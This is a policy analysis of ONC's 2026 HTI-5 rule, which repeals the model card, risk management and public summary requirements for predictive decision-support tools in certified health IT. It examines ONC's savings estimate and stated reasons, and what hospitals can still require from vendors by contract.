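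WEDI's *OMB Reviewing Final Rules for HTI-5 and Transparency in Coverage* (2026) reported that the White House budget office was reviewing the final rule by August, when ONC had aimed to publish it. ONC released the text on 26 October and published it two days later. The rule also restored ONC's old name.

ONC scaled back much of the proposal. It removed 14 criteria instead of the proposed 34, and kept 39 unchanged instead of 19. It also delayed its decisions on information blocking, the practice of withholding electronic health data (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). But it went ahead with the change to the requirements for predictive tools.

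The EHR Association (2026), which represents vendors of electronic records, said it was pleased that ONC had adopted a number of its recommendations and dropped some proposals that worried it. Its short statement does not mention model cards, so it is weak evidence of how much vendors wanted this change.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which reports to Congress on major rules, published its review on 16 November. The opening summary of GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* states that GAO "found" that the rule reduces burden and supports innovation, but in the letter itself GAO attributes that view to the health department. GAO reviewed whether the department had followed the required procedural steps, so its report is not an independent finding that the repeal is a good idea.

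### What goes and what stays

| Provision | Subject | From 28 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| § 170.315(b)(11)(i) to (iii) | How users interact with, configure and select decision support | Stays |
| § 170.315(b)(11)(iv) and (v) | Source attributes, and users' access to them | Goes |
| § 170.315(b)(11)(vi) | Risk analysis, mitigation and governance | Goes |
| § 170.402(b)(4) | Ongoing review and updating | Goes |
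| § 170.523(f)(1)(xxi) | Public summary | Lapses with paragraph (vi) |

*ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the paragraphs that ONC removed. ONC kept the decision support criterion. Paragraph (iii), as reprinted in ONC's guide to the criterion, names both evidence-based and predictive tools, and certified software must still support both. A record system will therefore have to let a hospital switch on a predictive tool, but it will no longer need a place to record what data the tool was trained on.

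Paragraph (iv) lists 13 source attributes for conventional alerts as well as the 31 entries for predictive tools. The first of the 13 is the citation of the research or guideline behind the advice. If the whole paragraph is removed, as Pennic's list indicates, a requirement dating back to 2012 to show the source of an alert will be removed with it. Most discussion of HTI-5 has overlooked this because ONC and its critics have both argued about "AI model cards".

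Section 170.523 requires the public summary, and ONC proposed "conforming edits" to that section. The summary describes the practices in paragraph (vi), so once that paragraph is removed, developers will have nothing they must summarise. They may leave their existing summaries online, but the program will not require them to keep the summaries accurate.

HTI-1 relied on developers' own attestations and never provided for federal certification audits of how developers monitor their models. Pennic nevertheless describes the removal of paragraph (vi) as relief from such audits.

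### How much the change saves

ONC estimates the savings from HTI-5 at $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, including all 14 removed criteria, so it is not an estimate of what model cards and risk management alone cost developers.

The published total also covers all future years, not one. ONC estimated savings of $108.1 million a year from 2027, assumed they would continue forever, and discounted them at 7% a year. The present value of a constant annual sum that continues forever is that sum divided by the discount rate. Here, $108.1 million divided by 0.07 is about $1.54 billion, close to the published total. A lower discount rate would give a larger total for the same yearly savings.

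ONC had estimated savings of $1.53 billion for the proposal on the same basis, so the estimate rose slightly even though ONC dropped 20 of the 34 proposed removals. Either those 20 criteria cost developers very little or ONC changed its other figures. If the criteria cost little, most of the savings must come from the parts of the proposal that ONC kept. The predictive tool requirements could account for a large share of those savings, but the totals alone aren't enough to calculate it.

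ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Information Session* (2026) put the first-year saving at more than 1.4 million hours, or 4,000 hours for the average developer. The average is about the yearly hours of two full-time workers, and the two figures together imply around 350 developers. Divided among 350 developers, the final rule's $108.1 million comes to roughly $300,000 each per year. These averages probably hide large differences between a company that sells full hospital systems and one with a single small product.

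The savings are forecasts, which ONC based in the proposal on the cost estimates in its earlier rules. Any saving on the predictive tool requirements therefore comes largely from what ONC expected them to cost before any developer had complied. Developers that keep managing these risks will save only the cost of documenting and certifying the work, while those that stop will save more but their tools may become less safe. ONC put no dollar value on that possibility in the proposal, where the only cost it estimated was $284,132 for people to read the document.

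### ONC's reasons and the replies

Nonalgorithmic reports three reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal nondiscrimination rule.

ONC is probably right about clinicians. A doctor with a deteriorating patient will not stop to read 31 entries about a sepsis score, and Nonalgorithmic, which criticises the repeal, accepts this. It replies, as some commenters did, that the main readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Such a team might read the entries once, before the hospital switches a tool on, so its reading would hardly show up in figures on use during care. The medical centre handbook supports this reply.

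However, HTI-1 did not serve those teams especially well, because they could see the source attributes only inside software the hospital already had. Low use by clinicians was a good reason to move the information to where buyers could read it before signing a contract, but a weaker reason to stop requiring it.

This finding is even less relevant to the other two duties, risk management and the public summary. A developer that analyses its sepsis alert, finds that it misses more cases in one group of patients and retrains it has helped those patients even if no clinician reads about it. The public summary was for people outside the hospital as well as for customers, and the relevant evidence would be how often buyers, patients and researchers opened the links and what they did as a result. ONC used the term "model card" for the whole package, which made it easy to treat a finding about one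 screen as a case against all the requirements.

The better argument against the risk management and summary requirements is that nobody had shown they worked, either before HTI-1 or in the two years since. That argument would also have supported doing a study, or requiring a few results to be published, before repeal.

The claim about investment is plausible for small companies. Documenting and analysing a model takes about the same work whether ten hospitals use it or a thousand, so the burden per customer is greater for a firm with few customers. Developers could also avoid HTI-1's risk management duty, with no gain in safety, by leaving hospitals to connect outside models themselves. To test the claim, ONC would need to compare the number of predictive tools developers offered before and after January 2025, or ask developers which products they had shelved.

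Tom Keane, the National Coordinator, said that certification should "establish the floor healthcare needs without becoming the ceiling". HTI-1 set no performance limits, so it is hard to see how it could have been a ceiling. A separate objection is that it may have taken staff away from other work.

ONC's third reason depends on whether other regulators cover the same tools. The FDA regulates software that counts as a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some decision support from that category, including certain software whose recommendations a clinician can independently check. It also excluded administrative software, so the FDA does not review a scheduling or billing model. Nonalgorithmic points out that many tools inside electronic records fall outside device review. For those tools, HTI-1 was the federal rule that required the developer to look for risks.

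There is also some tension between relying on the exclusion and removing the source attributes. Congress excluded decision support on the understanding that clinicians could review the basis for a recommendation, which includes the training data and test results if the model learned from data. Vendors that want to stay outside FDA regulation may therefore have to explain their tools anyway, but this will not apply to tools that the FDA excludes for other reasons.

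The nondiscrimination rule, at 45 CFR 92.210, covers hospitals and other health organisations that receive federal money. They must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their decision support tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The rule is stronger than HTI-1 in one way, because it applies even to models that a hospital built itself.

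But the rule ONC is relying on replaces only part of what HTI-5 removes. It addresses discrimination, which overlaps with one of HTI-1's eight characteristics, but it doesn't address a model that is equally inaccurate for everyone. It also places the duty on the hospital, which often cannot see inside a vendor's model. The source attributes covered the use of several protected traits as inputs, so HTI-5 removes a ready source of the information hospitals need to comply with the rule.

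### What hospitals can still require by contract

Hospitals can write the repealed requirements into their purchase agreements. Nonalgorithmic recommends making the 31 source attributes a contract term, with new entries each time the vendor updates the model. A hospital with a checklist like the handbook's will need a similar term, because federal certification will no longer require the documents after 28 December.

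Buyers can also use contracts to require more than HTI-1 did. The buyer of a sepsis alert could have the vendor report the share of cases the tool catches in each patient group, which HTI-1 did not require. It could also ask for the risk analysis itself, set a limit on the gap between groups, and reserve the right to suspend the tool and stop paying if the gap exceeds that limit. Buyers can take contract language on monitoring and on models from other companies from the NIST framework.

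Hospitals will also have to monitor tools in use. Nonalgorithmic advises them to record which alerts staff override, which outputs they reverse and how long each review takes. It draws on WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states in which companies use AI to help decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas the AI approved 62% of requests. Clinicians reviewed the rest and raised the figure to 84%, so they approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. These figures are public because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for the records. WISeR is not certified record software, and HTI-1's source attributes would not have required a reversal rate, so the case supports keeping such records more than it supports the model cards.

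Contracts will probably work best for large hospital systems, which have lawyers, data scientists and enough business to get a vendor to negotiate. A small hospital may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and switching record systems to get better terms would be expensive and disruptive. Each hospital will also have to ask for the same facts separately, and vendors may insist on keeping the answers confidential. Patients and researchers are not parties to these contracts and will have no right to see what the vendor discloses.
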